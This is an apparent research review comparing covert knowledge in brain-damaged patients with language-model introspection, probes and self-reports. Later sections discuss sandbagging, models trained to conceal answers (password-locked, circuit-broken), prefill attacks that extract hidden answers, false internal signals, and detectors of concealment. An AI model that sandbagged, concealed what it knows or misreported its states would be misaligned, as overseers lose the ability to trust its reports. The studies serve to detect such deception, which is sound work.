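*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, October 2026) showed how much it matters whether a model can choose its text. When Gemma-4-31B wrote its own sentences, it moved scores based on its activations by 24 points, on a scale where 100 points covers nearly the whole normal range. But it moved scores based on other models' activations by similar amounts. It had probably learned from the feedback which sentences scored well, which doesn't require access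 to its own activations.

When the sentence was fixed, only three of ten models showed any control over the score. By the 30th turn, Qwen3.5-27B scored 1.8 points higher when trying to raise the score than when trying to lower it. The difference was 1.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 for Gemma-4-31B. For the other seven, the difference was within 0.2 points of zero. If scores for ordinary sentences follow a normal distribution, 1.8 points is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

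These effects are tiny compared with those of telling a model to think about bread. That instruction names the concept, so the model only has to keep it active, whereas a model given a score has to discover what to change. Baldelli and colleagues sometimes told the models how the score worked, but this made no difference to the two Qwen models. Many of the scores used directions with no simple meaning, so even an accurate description may have given the models little to act on.

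### What a yes-or-no channel would need

Monti's patient came close to having a usable communication channel. To rely on it for important decisions, an examiner would want more than six questions, including some that check whether the patient is still following the instructions. Swapping the meanings of the two activities halfway through would rule out a general tendency towards one of them. If neither pattern of brain activity appeared, the examiner would have to record "no answer" rather than "no". Repeating each question would also help. If each answer were independently right 80% of the time, the majority of five answers would be right 94% of the time.

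None of the experiments in which models copied a sentence tested a channel of this kind, because the prompt told the model which concept to represent. To test one, researchers could tell a model to copy a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits if the answer to a question is yes and about aquariums if it is no. Both concepts would appear in every prompt, so mentioning them could not reveal the answer. The researchers would also need to swap which concept means yes between trials. Otherwise a probe might detect the model's ordinary representation of the right answer, which could be there even if the model wasn't trying to signal it.

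The results for single concepts suggest that some models could do this and others could not. If the two states differed by *d′* and varied equally, an examiner who placed the boundary halfway between them would read a single answer correctly with probability Φ(*d′*/2). This probability is over 99% for Gemma 3 27B, with a *d′* of 6, but only 66% for GPT-OSS 20B, with a *d′* of 0.83. The examiner would have to choose the layer and the boundary using one set of questions and test them on another. The model would also have to work out the answer while copying. Claude's silent arithmetic suggests this is possible for easy questions.

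The neurofeedback tests are further from providing a channel. Tests of reporting would need labels that nobody could predict from the text, and the model would have to report through its activations rather than in words. Tests of control already hold the text fixed, but the model would have to raise or lower its score according to an answer rather than an instruction, and by much more than two points.

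An internal channel depends on cooperation, just as speech does. A patient who does not want to answer can stop imagining, and a model that conceals something in its output could also send a false internal signal. The channel is useful to patients because their injuries have blocked every other way of answering. A model can usually write its answer, but training may have stopped it from writing particular words, as it did in the model that plays Taboo. That model would be a good test case because the researchers chose its secret word and could check whether its internal answers were true.

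## Mistaken self-reports in patients and models

A subject can cooperate fully and still give wrong answers about itself. Some neurological patients confidently give false accounts of what they can see or why they did something, with no sign of wanting to mislead anyone. Psychologists call this confabulation. Language models also give false accounts of themselves, and when an account doesn't match the model's activations, researchers have to decide whether the mismatch is a mistake or a lie.

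### The shovel and the chicken coop

*Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* describes a classic experiment by Gazzaniga and colleagues. They showed a split-brain patient a picture of a chicken claw on the right, which reached the left half of his brain, and a snowy scene on the left, which reached the right half. He then picked a related picture with each hand. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. When asked about the shovel, he said that it was for cleaning out the chicken coop, rather than saying "I don't know".

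The left half of his brain, which produced the answer, had never received the snow scene that led him to choose the shovel, so he was not knowingly hiding the real reason. It had only the claw, the sight of his hand on the shovel and some general knowledge about chickens. A bystander with the same information might well have offered the same explanation. His answer was an inference about his own behaviour that left out the actual cause, though he gave it as if he were simply reporting his reason.

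*A little history goes a long way* describes a simpler case, in which experimenters flashed the command "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood, and when they asked him why, he said he needed to stretch. People often stand up for that reason, so the answer alone would give a listener no reason to doubt it. According to the review *Visuospatial Neglect*, some patients with neglect also give ordinary excuses when asked how they could miss every target on the left of a page, such as being tired or finding the task boring.

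### Denying blindness and paralysis

*Facial blindsight* (Solcà, Guggisberg and colleagues, 2015) describes A.M., a 67-year-old man who had a stroke on both sides of the brain around the time of a heart operation. He could not detect a hand waving in front of his eyes, yet he denied any trouble seeing, a condition called Anton's syndrome. When he heard someone in the room, he said the person was wearing red clothes and a green hat, which he had imagined.

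A.M. nevertheless seemed to know some of his therapists by sight, so the researchers gave him forced-choice tests. He distinguished real faces from jumbled ones 82% of the time and his own therapists from those in other departments 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50% on both tests. He also sorted faces into actors, politicians, sportsmen and unknown people with 75% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. He did no better than chance with simple shapes or with drawings of animals and objects. Each test repeated the same 20 to 24 pictures on three days, so the trials were not independent, but his scores for faces are too high for this to matter much.

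When Solcà and colleagues showed A.M. a picture of his wife, he identified her as his best friend, a man who came to see him daily. He correctly reported knowing the face well but misidentified the person. Covert knowledge can therefore shape part of a confabulation, but a listener who didn't know the right answer couldn't tell which part.

These tests show that A.M. had information about faces that he could not report, but not that he had any information about being blind. Most of the evidence that patients register the deficit they deny comes from people with paralysis on one side of the body. *The neurological implications of metacognition* puts the rate of denial at 10% to 18% among acute stroke patients with weakness on one side. Such patients may say they can raise the affected arm or climb stairs, and *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*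 notes that some claim to have made a movement they did not make.

*Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reports that some of these patients avoid tasks that require the paralysed limb while still denying the paralysis. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes a 2007 experiment in which Nardone and colleagues looked for a subtler sign. Patients responded to targets while distracting words appeared. They were slower than healthy people when the words were about paralysis, but not when they were neutral.

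The slower responses show that the words had some special significance for the patients. But the patients may have simply learned to associate the words with unpleasant experiences since the stroke, which doesn't require knowing that their own arm does not move. Avoiding two-handed tasks is better evidence of that knowledge because it fits the particular deficit, although a patient could learn to avoid tasks that go badly without registering why.

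Explanations of the denial differ on how much the patient knows. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* proposes that damage to the right hemisphere cuts off the "interpreter", Gazzaniga's name for the left-hemisphere system that explains a person's actions. On that view, the patient is much like the man with the shovel. Another theory is that the brain fails to detect the mismatch between an intended movement and the result, and that emotion may contribute by making awareness intolerable. If emotion does keep the patient from knowing, the denial has a motive, but the patient may still believe it.

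### Answers about a blank image

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can also describe things that are not there. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) tested nine open models on 1,000 questions each, with every picture replaced by a plain black image. Linear probes on the activations distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model. Yet the models still invented answers, at rates ranging from 1.1% to 99.4% across the nine.

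The probes may have succeeded by detecting little more than darkness. A black image differs from a photograph in nearly every pixel, and in eight of the models the probe's accuracy was above 99% from the first layer. Hong and Quan conclude only that the activations register the missing image, not that the models use this information.

They also looked for signs of it in the models' output probabilities. For statements such as "The image is completely black", they measured

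registration = largest value of [*S*(statement, black image) − *S*(statement, real image)],

where *S* is the average log-probability of the statement's tokens. They required a value above 1.5, which means that the average token became at least 4.5 times as likely. A second measure checked that blacking out the image also changed the probabilities of the words in the model's answer. In 28.1% of the 9,000 cases, the model passed both tests and still invented an answer. In 47.8% it passed both and refused, or said that the image was blank. (Earlier versions of the paper gave 75.9% for the first figure because they counted many refusals as inventions.)

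| Model | Invented an answer | Invented one after passing both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 40.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 71.8% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 31.9% |

Pixtral and Molmo2 behave alike, but apparently for different reasons. In 43% of Molmo2's cases, the black image hardly raised the probability of saying the image was black, although a probe could detect the difference almost perfectly. In Pixtral, the information usually did affect the output probabilities, but the model still gave an invented answer. Two people judged a sample of the responses and agreed that 25 from models that had passed both tests were invented. Of these, 20 gave readers no sign that anything was wrong with the image.

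A habit of answering could explain much of this. "How many people are there?" calls for a number, and some questions have a likely answer even without a picture. The larger Qwen2.5 model invented answers after passing both tests more often than the smaller one (40.1% against 25.5%), while the newer Qwen3 models almost never did. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in post-training explains the difference, but their data cannot separate its effect from that of other changes.

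### Injected concepts

When a model describes its own internal state, an examiner usually has nothing to check the description against. Concept injection provides a check by creating a known state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into them and asked whether they detected one. On some trials, he added the direction representing a word to the model's activations. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Without an injection, the standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials.

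Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and does not come from the model reading its own earlier output. The report must also come from a representation of the state as a state, not just from a tendency to say the injected word. He did not show directly that this last condition was met. But he first asked the model whether there was an injection, because a tendency to say "bread" does not obviously make "yes" more likely. The same injections also did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

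Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection 54% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 32% of the time, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials, respectively. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses. Wrong guesses came earlier in the response than right ones. When the injection stopped before the answer began, the model detected it about as often but, at later layers, mentioned the concept much less.

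Lederman and Mahowald infer that these models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's influential account of human introspection, in which people notice something real about their own processing and make up the rest. On this reading, the answer "apple" is a confabulation, like the chicken coop explanation, but the model is right that something is unusual.

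Even Qwen's ability to detect injections is partly in doubt. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so of itself. At one of the better settings, it said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It still said yes more often when asked about its own injection at the better settings, so a tendency to agree does not fully explain its answers.

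Singh and colleagues raised a different objection. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed the original test also reported injections in these trials. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference. The models may have detected that something was odd without identifying its source. Lindsey's result still shows that an internal change can cause a correct report, but simple detectors such as smoke alarms also meet that standard.

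Another of Lindsey's experiments is more like the case of the split-brain patient who chose a shovel. Lindsey asked a model for the word that a sentence brought to mind, but wrote the reply himself, for instance "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that it was an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the reply, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect, so the model seems to have used its earlier activations to answer. The patient could not do something similar, because the half of his brain that spoke held no trace of the plan to choose a shovel.

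### A signal that fades before the answer

A model can also deny that a concept was injected into it even when the injection changes its output probabilities. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first turn of a conversation, removed it, and asked about it in the next turn. The text of the first turn was fixed, so the model could not infer the injection from anything it had written. The injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, so anyone reading the answers would have seen only "no".

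The researchers then added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states. With the document, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. If the document had only made the model readier to say "yes", both figures should have risen. When the two figures are treated as false-alarm and hit rates, sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about 0.1 to 2.2, which a greater readiness to say "yes" cannot explain.

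Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens and found that the signal appeared well after the layers where they had injected the concept, peaked around layer 60 of 64 and dropped sharply in the last two or three. The drop may mean that the model suppresses what it knows. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post about the work, the team mentions sandbagging and a trained habit of denial as possible explanations, and also suggests that the last layers may fall back on a cautious answer when a question is unfamiliar. The experiments do not distinguish these explanations.

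There are other reasons for caution. In some conditions, the injection changed answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, more than it changed answers about the injection. The helpful document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. When Qwen could choose from a list of nine concepts, its late layers often favoured the right one, but Lederman and Mahowald point out that injecting a concept makes its name more likely whether or not the model recognises the injection.

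A model may also fail to report an injected concept because it mistakes the concept for something else. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected concepts into a vision-language model while it processed a picture. Adding a direction associated with reporting restored correct reports under one prompt, but under another the model reported more injections without naming the concepts correctly. In some conditions, the model frequently described the injected concept as visible in the picture, much as A.M. described clothes he had only imagined.

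*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a state that untrained models almost never reported. Injecting a "pain" direction changed a model's behaviour, a probe could still detect the direction where the model formed its answer, and the model could be trained to name it without error. But without that training, models reported it no more often than in matched control conditions, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

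### Predicting one's own judgements

A model might report its ordinary states better than injected ones, which are artificial. The models that Xia and colleagues tested could not identify which words they had on the tip of the tongue, but recalling a word is a special case. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tests something language models do all the time: assign a higher probability to one sentence than to another.

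For two sentences that differ in one detail of grammar, they calculated a model's preference directly as

log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2).

They also asked the model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training. Without this comparison, researchers could mistake knowledge that all good models share for self-knowledge.

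Across 21 open models, Song and colleagues found no such advantage, either for grammar or for choosing the next word in a text. The comparison with near-twins is demanding, because a model that read its own probabilities perfectly would also predict its twin's quite well. Stronger evidence comes from the grammar questions that divided the models, where the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was never above 0.25. The models did well on the full set of questions, whether measured by their answers or by their probabilities, so they had not misunderstood the task. They seem to answer grammar questions from knowledge that is partly separate from what they use to write.

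### Do a decision and its report share a cause?

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, propose a test that does not require checking what a report says. They call a report faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if the process it describes also causes the report. A report could be faithful without being grounded, just as a patient could invent a reason that happens to be right. The paper calls a model that gives such reports a correct confabulator.

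They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, such as washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character had five hidden weights *p*, for features such as noise and price, and preferred the product with the higher score

*p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*₅*x*₅,

where the *x* values describe the product. The training data contained only choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighed each feature. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated only about 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000 the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report.

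Atkinson and colleagues then trained small additions to each of the model's two stages on new characters, one character at a time. They estimated how much each part of an addition contributed to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Over 32 pairs, the average similarity was 0.34 for models with faithful reports and 0.08 for the others. The parts that mattered most for one task also recovered more of the other task in the faithful models than in the others.

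The scores overlap too much to judge a single model. If they were normally distributed with the reported spreads, a random faithful model would score higher than a random unfaithful one about 82% of the time. Every faithful model was also built on the later stage of training and every unfaithful one on the earlier stage, so part of the difference may come from the extra training. The test measures grounding rather than honesty, so a model that used its real preferences to misstate them might also show a high similarity.

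### False reports and dishonest ones

At step 1,000, the model in that experiment misreported its own preferences, and a probe might well have found the right ones in its activations. Nothing in its training had connected what it had learned about choosing with what it said, so it was not lying. In an even clearer case, described in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked a model which one it was. Early in training, a probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance. By the end, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. A probe did better than chance even on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and cannot be hiding anything.

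A false report is dishonest only if the subject can access the truth when answering and says something else in order to mislead. If a probe's result differs from the subject's report, that shows at most that the information was somewhere in the system, as the snow scene was in the patient's brain. If the evidence is a description from a natural language autoencoder, the description may be wrong rather than the report.

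To show that a false report is dishonest, an examiner needs evidence that the patient or model had access to the truth when reporting. Prefill attacks provide this evidence for the model that denies knowing the user's gender, because they elicit the answer without changing the model's weights. The split-brain patient, by contrast, could not have named the snow scene however the examiner phrased the question. Access alone does not prove dishonesty, though. The document that helped Qwen report injections may have given it a way to use the signal rather than overcome any reluctance.

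An examiner could also test for a motive by asking the same question and changing only the consequences of the answer, for instance by telling the model in half of the trials that a high score will lead to retraining. Errors caused by ignorance should be about the same in both halves, so errors that appear mainly when a high score would lead to retraining suggest a motive. Similar errors in both halves do not prove ignorance, however, because a model that has learned to deny something may deny it whatever the consequences.

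The most direct evidence would come from changing what the model takes to be true. Suppose a model represents Paris as the right answer but says "Lyon". If steering made it represent Lyon as right, a model that was concealing the answer should stop saying "Lyon", because it has to avoid the truth. A model that was merely mistaken would have no reason to change its answer. The split-brain patient's story would not change in such a test. If the hidden picture had been a vegetable garden, his left hand might still have chosen the shovel, and he would presumably still have talked about the chicken coop. Dingeto's direction for recognised answers could be used for this experiment. But a model can also do badly on purpose without first working out the truth, as Llama did when it was told to underperform and fell back on options E and F. Such a model's answers would not change either.

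## Does the measurement show more than the report?

Asking whether a false report is a lie or a mistake assumes that the subject has information the report leaves out. The usual evidence is that the subject fails a direct test while a skin response, reaction time or probe succeeds. But this can happen even when both measurements contain exactly the same information.

Suppose a person guesses which of two pictures appeared and is right on 52% of 400 trials. A researcher also predicts the picture from the person's reaction times in another task and is right on 52% of 5,000 trials. To judge whether a score *p* over *n* trials differs from guessing, the researcher calculates

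*z* = (*p* − 0.5)/√(0.25/*n*).

For the direct test, *z* is 0.02/0.025, or 0.8, which could easily happen by chance. For the reaction times, it is 0.02/0.0071, or 2.8, which would happen by chance only about once in 200 experiments. By convention, a result is significant if *z* is above about 2, so only the second result is significant. The two measures were equally accurate and differed only in the number of trials, but the researcher might mistake the difference in significance for evidence that the person processed the pictures unconsciously without being able to tell them apart.

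*Number processing outside awareness?* (Zerweck, Kao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the error with the weights of newborn babies. Boys weigh about 100 grams more than girls on average, so someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight will be right about 55% of the time. Yet the difference between the average weights of 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls will be unmistakable. A measure can therefore show a significant difference between averages and still be poor at classifying single cases. Nor does a non-significant score on a short test mean that the subject has no ability.

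### One scale for both measures

The remedy is to express both measures in the same unit and test the difference between them. In the example with the pictures, the difference is zero, with a standard error of

√(0.025² + 0.0071²) = 0.026.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the short direct test. Reaction times would have to beat the direct test by about five percentage points for the difference to be significant, and even a million more reaction-time trials would hardly lower that threshold. A researcher who wants to show that an indirect test reveals more should therefore add trials to the direct test.

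Reaction times have to be converted into guesses before they can be compared with people's reports. Suppose people respond faster when a hidden number and a visible one match, meaning that both are above 5 or both are below it. Zerweck and colleagues find each person's median reaction time, treat every faster trial as a guess that the numbers matched and every slower one as a guess that they did not, and count the correct guesses. If 54% of the matching trials and 46% of the others are faster than the median, 54% of the guesses are correct, which corresponds to a sensitivity (*d′*) of 0.2.

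In the first experiment, 18 people did 256 trials of each task. As in earlier studies, the hidden number affected reaction times, while people classified it poorly when asked directly. On a common scale, however, the reaction times were no more sensitive than the direct answers. Reaction times also showed no advantage in two further experiments, which varied the contrast and duration of the hidden number. When the number was easy to see, the direct answers were better.

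Some of the evidence from patients has the same weakness. The prosopagnosic patient FE did not beat chance when asked whom he could confidently recognise (8 of 14 pairs), but did when asked which face seemed less unfamiliar (12 of 14). Even if he changed his answer on only four pairs, all from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a shift that one-sided, in either direction, one time in eight. These scores alone do not show that the second question drew out more knowledge than the first.

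Bauer's test of LF was better designed because LF's choices and his skin responses concerned the same five names, so each had a one-in-five chance of being right by guessing.

### Brain scans of healthy volunteers

Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, applied this standard to 16 studies that had claimed unconscious processing of pictures or words. They rarely had the results of individual trials, so they estimated the sensitivity of the brain activity from the published test statistic *t*:

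*d′* = *t* × *c*.

The factor *c* shrinks as the number of people and trials grows, which removes the advantage of a large sample. It also depends on how much people differ from one another compared with how much each person varies between trials. The researchers estimated that ratio from one study for which they had complete data.

In that study, 43 people tried to tell hidden faces from hidden houses and had a *d′* of 0.02. A classifier applied to their brain activity did significantly better than chance, but its *d′* was only 0.08. The difference of 0.06 had an interval from −0.02 to 0.14, so it could have been due to luck.

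Across all 16 studies, brain activity was significantly more sensitive than people's answers in only 8 of 80 conditions, and the answers were significantly more sensitive in two. If the two measures were always equally sensitive, chance would produce about two significant results in each direction. Eight is more than that, but all eight came from three studies, so they are not independent. The largest advantage, with a *d′* of 0.69 for brain activity and −0.05 for the answers, came from a study of five people.

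Several features of the original studies favoured brain activity over the direct task. People often did fewer trials of the direct task, sometimes outside the scanner, and had to remember what they saw until it was time to respond. A classifier's threshold could be set using all the data, while people had to set theirs as they went along. Streicher and colleagues also analysed the most promising brain areas and resolved ambiguities in favour of finding an advantage for brain activity.

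Critics object that the comparison has too little statistical power. This limits what the other 70 conditions can show, because treating a non-significant difference as proof of equality would repeat the original mistake. In the study of faces and houses, for example, the interval still includes an advantage of 0.14. Streicher and colleagues answer that a claim of unconscious processing needs this comparison, so data too weak for the comparison can't support the claim.

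The reanalysis covered only healthy volunteers, so it doesn't estimate how often covert knowledge would pass the same test in prosopagnosia or blindsight, where damage may have separated abilities that normally go together. It also excluded studies that relied on people's statements about whether they saw something. Those statements are central to research on blindsight, where researchers have compared GY's yes-no answers and forced choices on one scale since the 1990s.

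### An advantage at some timings

A more recent paper, *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues, 2026), did find an advantage. The experiment tested six people many times instead of many people a few times. A small arrow appeared for 12.5 milliseconds, and a larger arrow that hid it followed 12.5 to 75 milliseconds after the small one first appeared. People gave the small arrow's direction in one task and the large arrow's direction, as fast as they could, in the other. Responses to the large arrow were usually slower when the small one had pointed the other way.

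Each person practised both tasks and then did at least 3,360 trials of each. The researchers kept testing until, for most timings, the data favoured either an effect or its absence by at least ten to one. This gave them positive evidence of chance performance, which a non-significant result does not provide.

Three people could not tell the small arrow's direction at one or more timings between 25 and 50 milliseconds, although it affected their reaction times. When the researchers put both tasks on one scale, reaction times had the advantage over the direct task in 20 of the 36 combinations of person and timing, including all the cases where people could not tell the direction. Everyone showed this advantage at some timing, but nobody did at 12.5 milliseconds, where the small arrow did not affect reaction times. At a much longer delay of 300 milliseconds, everyone did better on the direct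 task.

Practice may matter. In the 2003 experiment that this one was based on, people had little instruction and performed at chance at every timing, while the six trained people in this experiment beat chance on average at every timing. Some of the six did well from the first session, so training may not explain the whole difference, but a direct test could easily underestimate what unprepared people saw.

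The direct task also put people at a disadvantage, because they had to wait 600 milliseconds after the large arrow disappeared before reporting the small arrow's direction, but could respond to the large arrow at once. They might have seen the small arrow briefly and forgotten it, or had an impression of it that they could not turn into an answer. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues therefore conclude that the priming was unconscious, but only by assuming that the direct task was at least as sensitive to the small arrow's direction as the indirect one.

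### Asking for the same information

In 1994 the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John made this assumption one of two requirements for claims of unconscious learning. The other was that the direct test ask for the information that produces the indirect effect. Suppose people learn to distinguish letter strings that follow a hidden rule from strings that break it, but cannot state the rule. They may have noticed that certain pairs of letters often occur together, and they could say so if asked about pairs. A question about the rule would miss this knowledge.

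The same requirement applies to patients. If a patient's skin responses separate familiar faces from unfamiliar ones, they should be compared with the patient's answers to "Have you seen this person before?" Answering "Who is this?" takes more knowledge than the skin responses reveal. The comparison with FE's brain responses meets this requirement, since he had classed every face as unfamiliar.

### A model that always says yes

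With a language model, the examiner can also choose among several kinds of output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested the very small model Qwen3-0.6B on 1,200 logic problems, each asking whether a proposed conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the conclusions did, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered "yes" every time. Yet a probe on its activations ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time, even for forms of argument not in the probe's training data.

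The model seems to hide a great deal if one compares the probe only with its answers. But before it answers, the model gives a score to each possible token, and it says "yes" if

*m* = score of "yes" − score of "no"

is above zero. This margin was above zero for every problem, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions and ranked them correctly 89% of the time. The model had an extremely lax criterion, 4.6 standard deviations from the middle of its margins. Moving the threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt did almost exactly the same.

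| Model | Correct answers | Margin ranks correctly | Probe ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 88.7% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 98.0% | 98.9% |

The 8B model gave fewer correct answers than the 4B model mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". In both models, the probe beat the margin by about one percentage point.

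The smallest model's knowledge was covert in the sense used here, because it was missing from the model's written answers. But most of it was available to anyone who could see the output probabilities. Only the difference between 89% and 96% required access to the activations.

Even the probe's 96% partly reflects the content of the conclusions alone. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe could still pick out valid conclusions 82% of the time, presumably because many of the altered ones were implausible. For conclusions in which two things had swapped roles, the figure was 59% without the premises and 92% with them. These cases are better evidence that the model had worked out what followed from the premises.

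A second task removed such clues. The model read a list of an ant's moves and judged a statement about where the ant ended up. Wrong positions looked just like right ones. On long paths, the probe reached 58% and the margin 54%, so there was little hidden knowledge to find. On short paths, the probe reached 70% and the margin 59%.

When the models wrote their own conclusions, their activations did not help predict whether those conclusions were correct. For the 4B model, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness about 95% of the time, compared with 82% for a probe of its activations. The models often failed by writing fragments, which any reader could see.

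### Detectors of concealment

These models had not learned to conceal anything, so their output might be unusually informative. Dingeto compared detectors on two models that other researchers had trained to underperform. One detector used the recognition probe and the other used only the model's output. The table shows how often each detector gave a higher score to a random concealed answer than to a random answer the model did not know.

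| Model | Activations | Output | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked | 89% | 85% | 93% |
| Circuit-broken | 85% | 86% | 90% |

Neither detector is clearly better across the two models. The combined scores are more informative, because they show whether the activations contain anything that the output lacks. If the two detectors relied on the same evidence, combining them would do about as well as using the better one alone, 89% and 86%. If their errors were independent and normally distributed, their sensitivities would combine as

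*d′* = √(*d′*₁² + *d′*₂²),

which would give about 95% and 93%. The actual results lie in between, so the activations added something new, though part of what they contained was also in the output.

Both models tended to give their false answers with low confidence, which helped the output detector. In a separate test, Dingeto told Gemma-2-9b to conceal answers and grouped its false answers by confidence. The output detector separated them from honest answers 99% of the time when the model was least confident and 68% when it was most confident. The activation detector stayed near 95%. Activations may be most useful for detecting confident lies, although this result comes from one model following an instruction.

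In other studies, how useful activations appear depends on what they are compared with. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect whether models are sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat a classifier that read the model's written reasoning by 16 percentage points, but it beat a simple measure of the model's uncertainty by only 3.3 points, with an interval from −7.4 to 14.1. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to information from the output improved error detection by 3 to 6 points on multiple-choice questions, but by less than half a point on a task where the output alone was already nearly perfect at predicting errors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a classifier trained to read the visible text predicted correct answers about as well as a probe.

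### Is the probe only reading the answer?

A probe can appear to detect knowledge that a model doesn't report when it is only detecting the model's answer. Suppose a model must choose between two options and always picks the wrong one. A probe trained on these trials can learn to detect which option the model is about to choose and output the other. It will be right every time, even if the activations don't separately represent the correct answer.

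Dingeto built a probe that read the model's choice of answer and was 98.5% accurate. To expose the problem, researchers can train a probe on trials in which the model answers honestly and test it on trials in which the model conceals the answer. The model's choice then no longer matches the correct answer, and the accuracy of Dingeto's probe fell to chance. The recognition probe passed the same test. Using four options also helps, because knowing which wrong answer the model will give still leaves three that could be correct.

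### Would another model's activations do as well?

Many probes predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. A probe's success might show that the model registers the limits of its own knowledge, or only that some questions are hard in general. To separate these possibilities, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) predicted which questions each of three models would answer correctly, both from its own activations and from those of other models given the same questions.

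On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that detected whether Gemma would succeed could also predict quite well whether Llama would. The researchers therefore looked at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual ones, a model's own activations gave slightly better predictions, by 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points in a version of the test that also included a larger model. They gave no advantage on the mathematical ones.

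This selection puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If that probe picks up signs that Gemma will succeed, those signs favor the wrong prediction on every question where Llama fails and Gemma does not. The small advantage of a model's own activations on factual questions is still evidence that they contain something specific to that model, but it may exaggerate how much they add.

Kim and Moon (2026) used a similar baseline in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*. They asked models to predict their accuracy on different kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts. When two kinds of task were compared, the predictions of 26 open models identified the harder one only 52% of the time. The baseline, which was the average accuracy of the other models, identified it 94% of the time.

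To isolate what was specific to a model, Kim and Moon removed the part of its accuracy that the other models' accuracy could predict. They did the same to its own predictions, then correlated what was left. The correlation was 0.12 for the stated predictions, with an interval that included zero, and 0.26 for the average probability that the model gave to its answers on just five questions of each kind. The models' answer probabilities therefore contained information about their particular weaknesses that their predictions lacked. Other models' answer probabilities did not show these weaknesses.

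Other models' results can even predict errors better than a probe, as they did when Xia and colleagues predicted which words a model would fail to name. For Chinese words, a formula based on four measures of an item's difficulty also beat the probes. The variation among the model's sampled answers and the probability it assigned to its answer were also better predictors than the probes. The probes could still be useful for predicting errors before a model answers.

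### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe that passes these comparisons may still read something that has no effect on the model. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a probe that could read a problem's difficulty from activations at every layer. In a preregistered test, the researchers pushed Qwen's activations along the probe's direction at layer 15. The probe's readings in later layers changed, so the intervention had reached them, but the length of the model's reasoning did not change. The test therefore provided no evidence that the model used the difficulty information to decide how long to reason.

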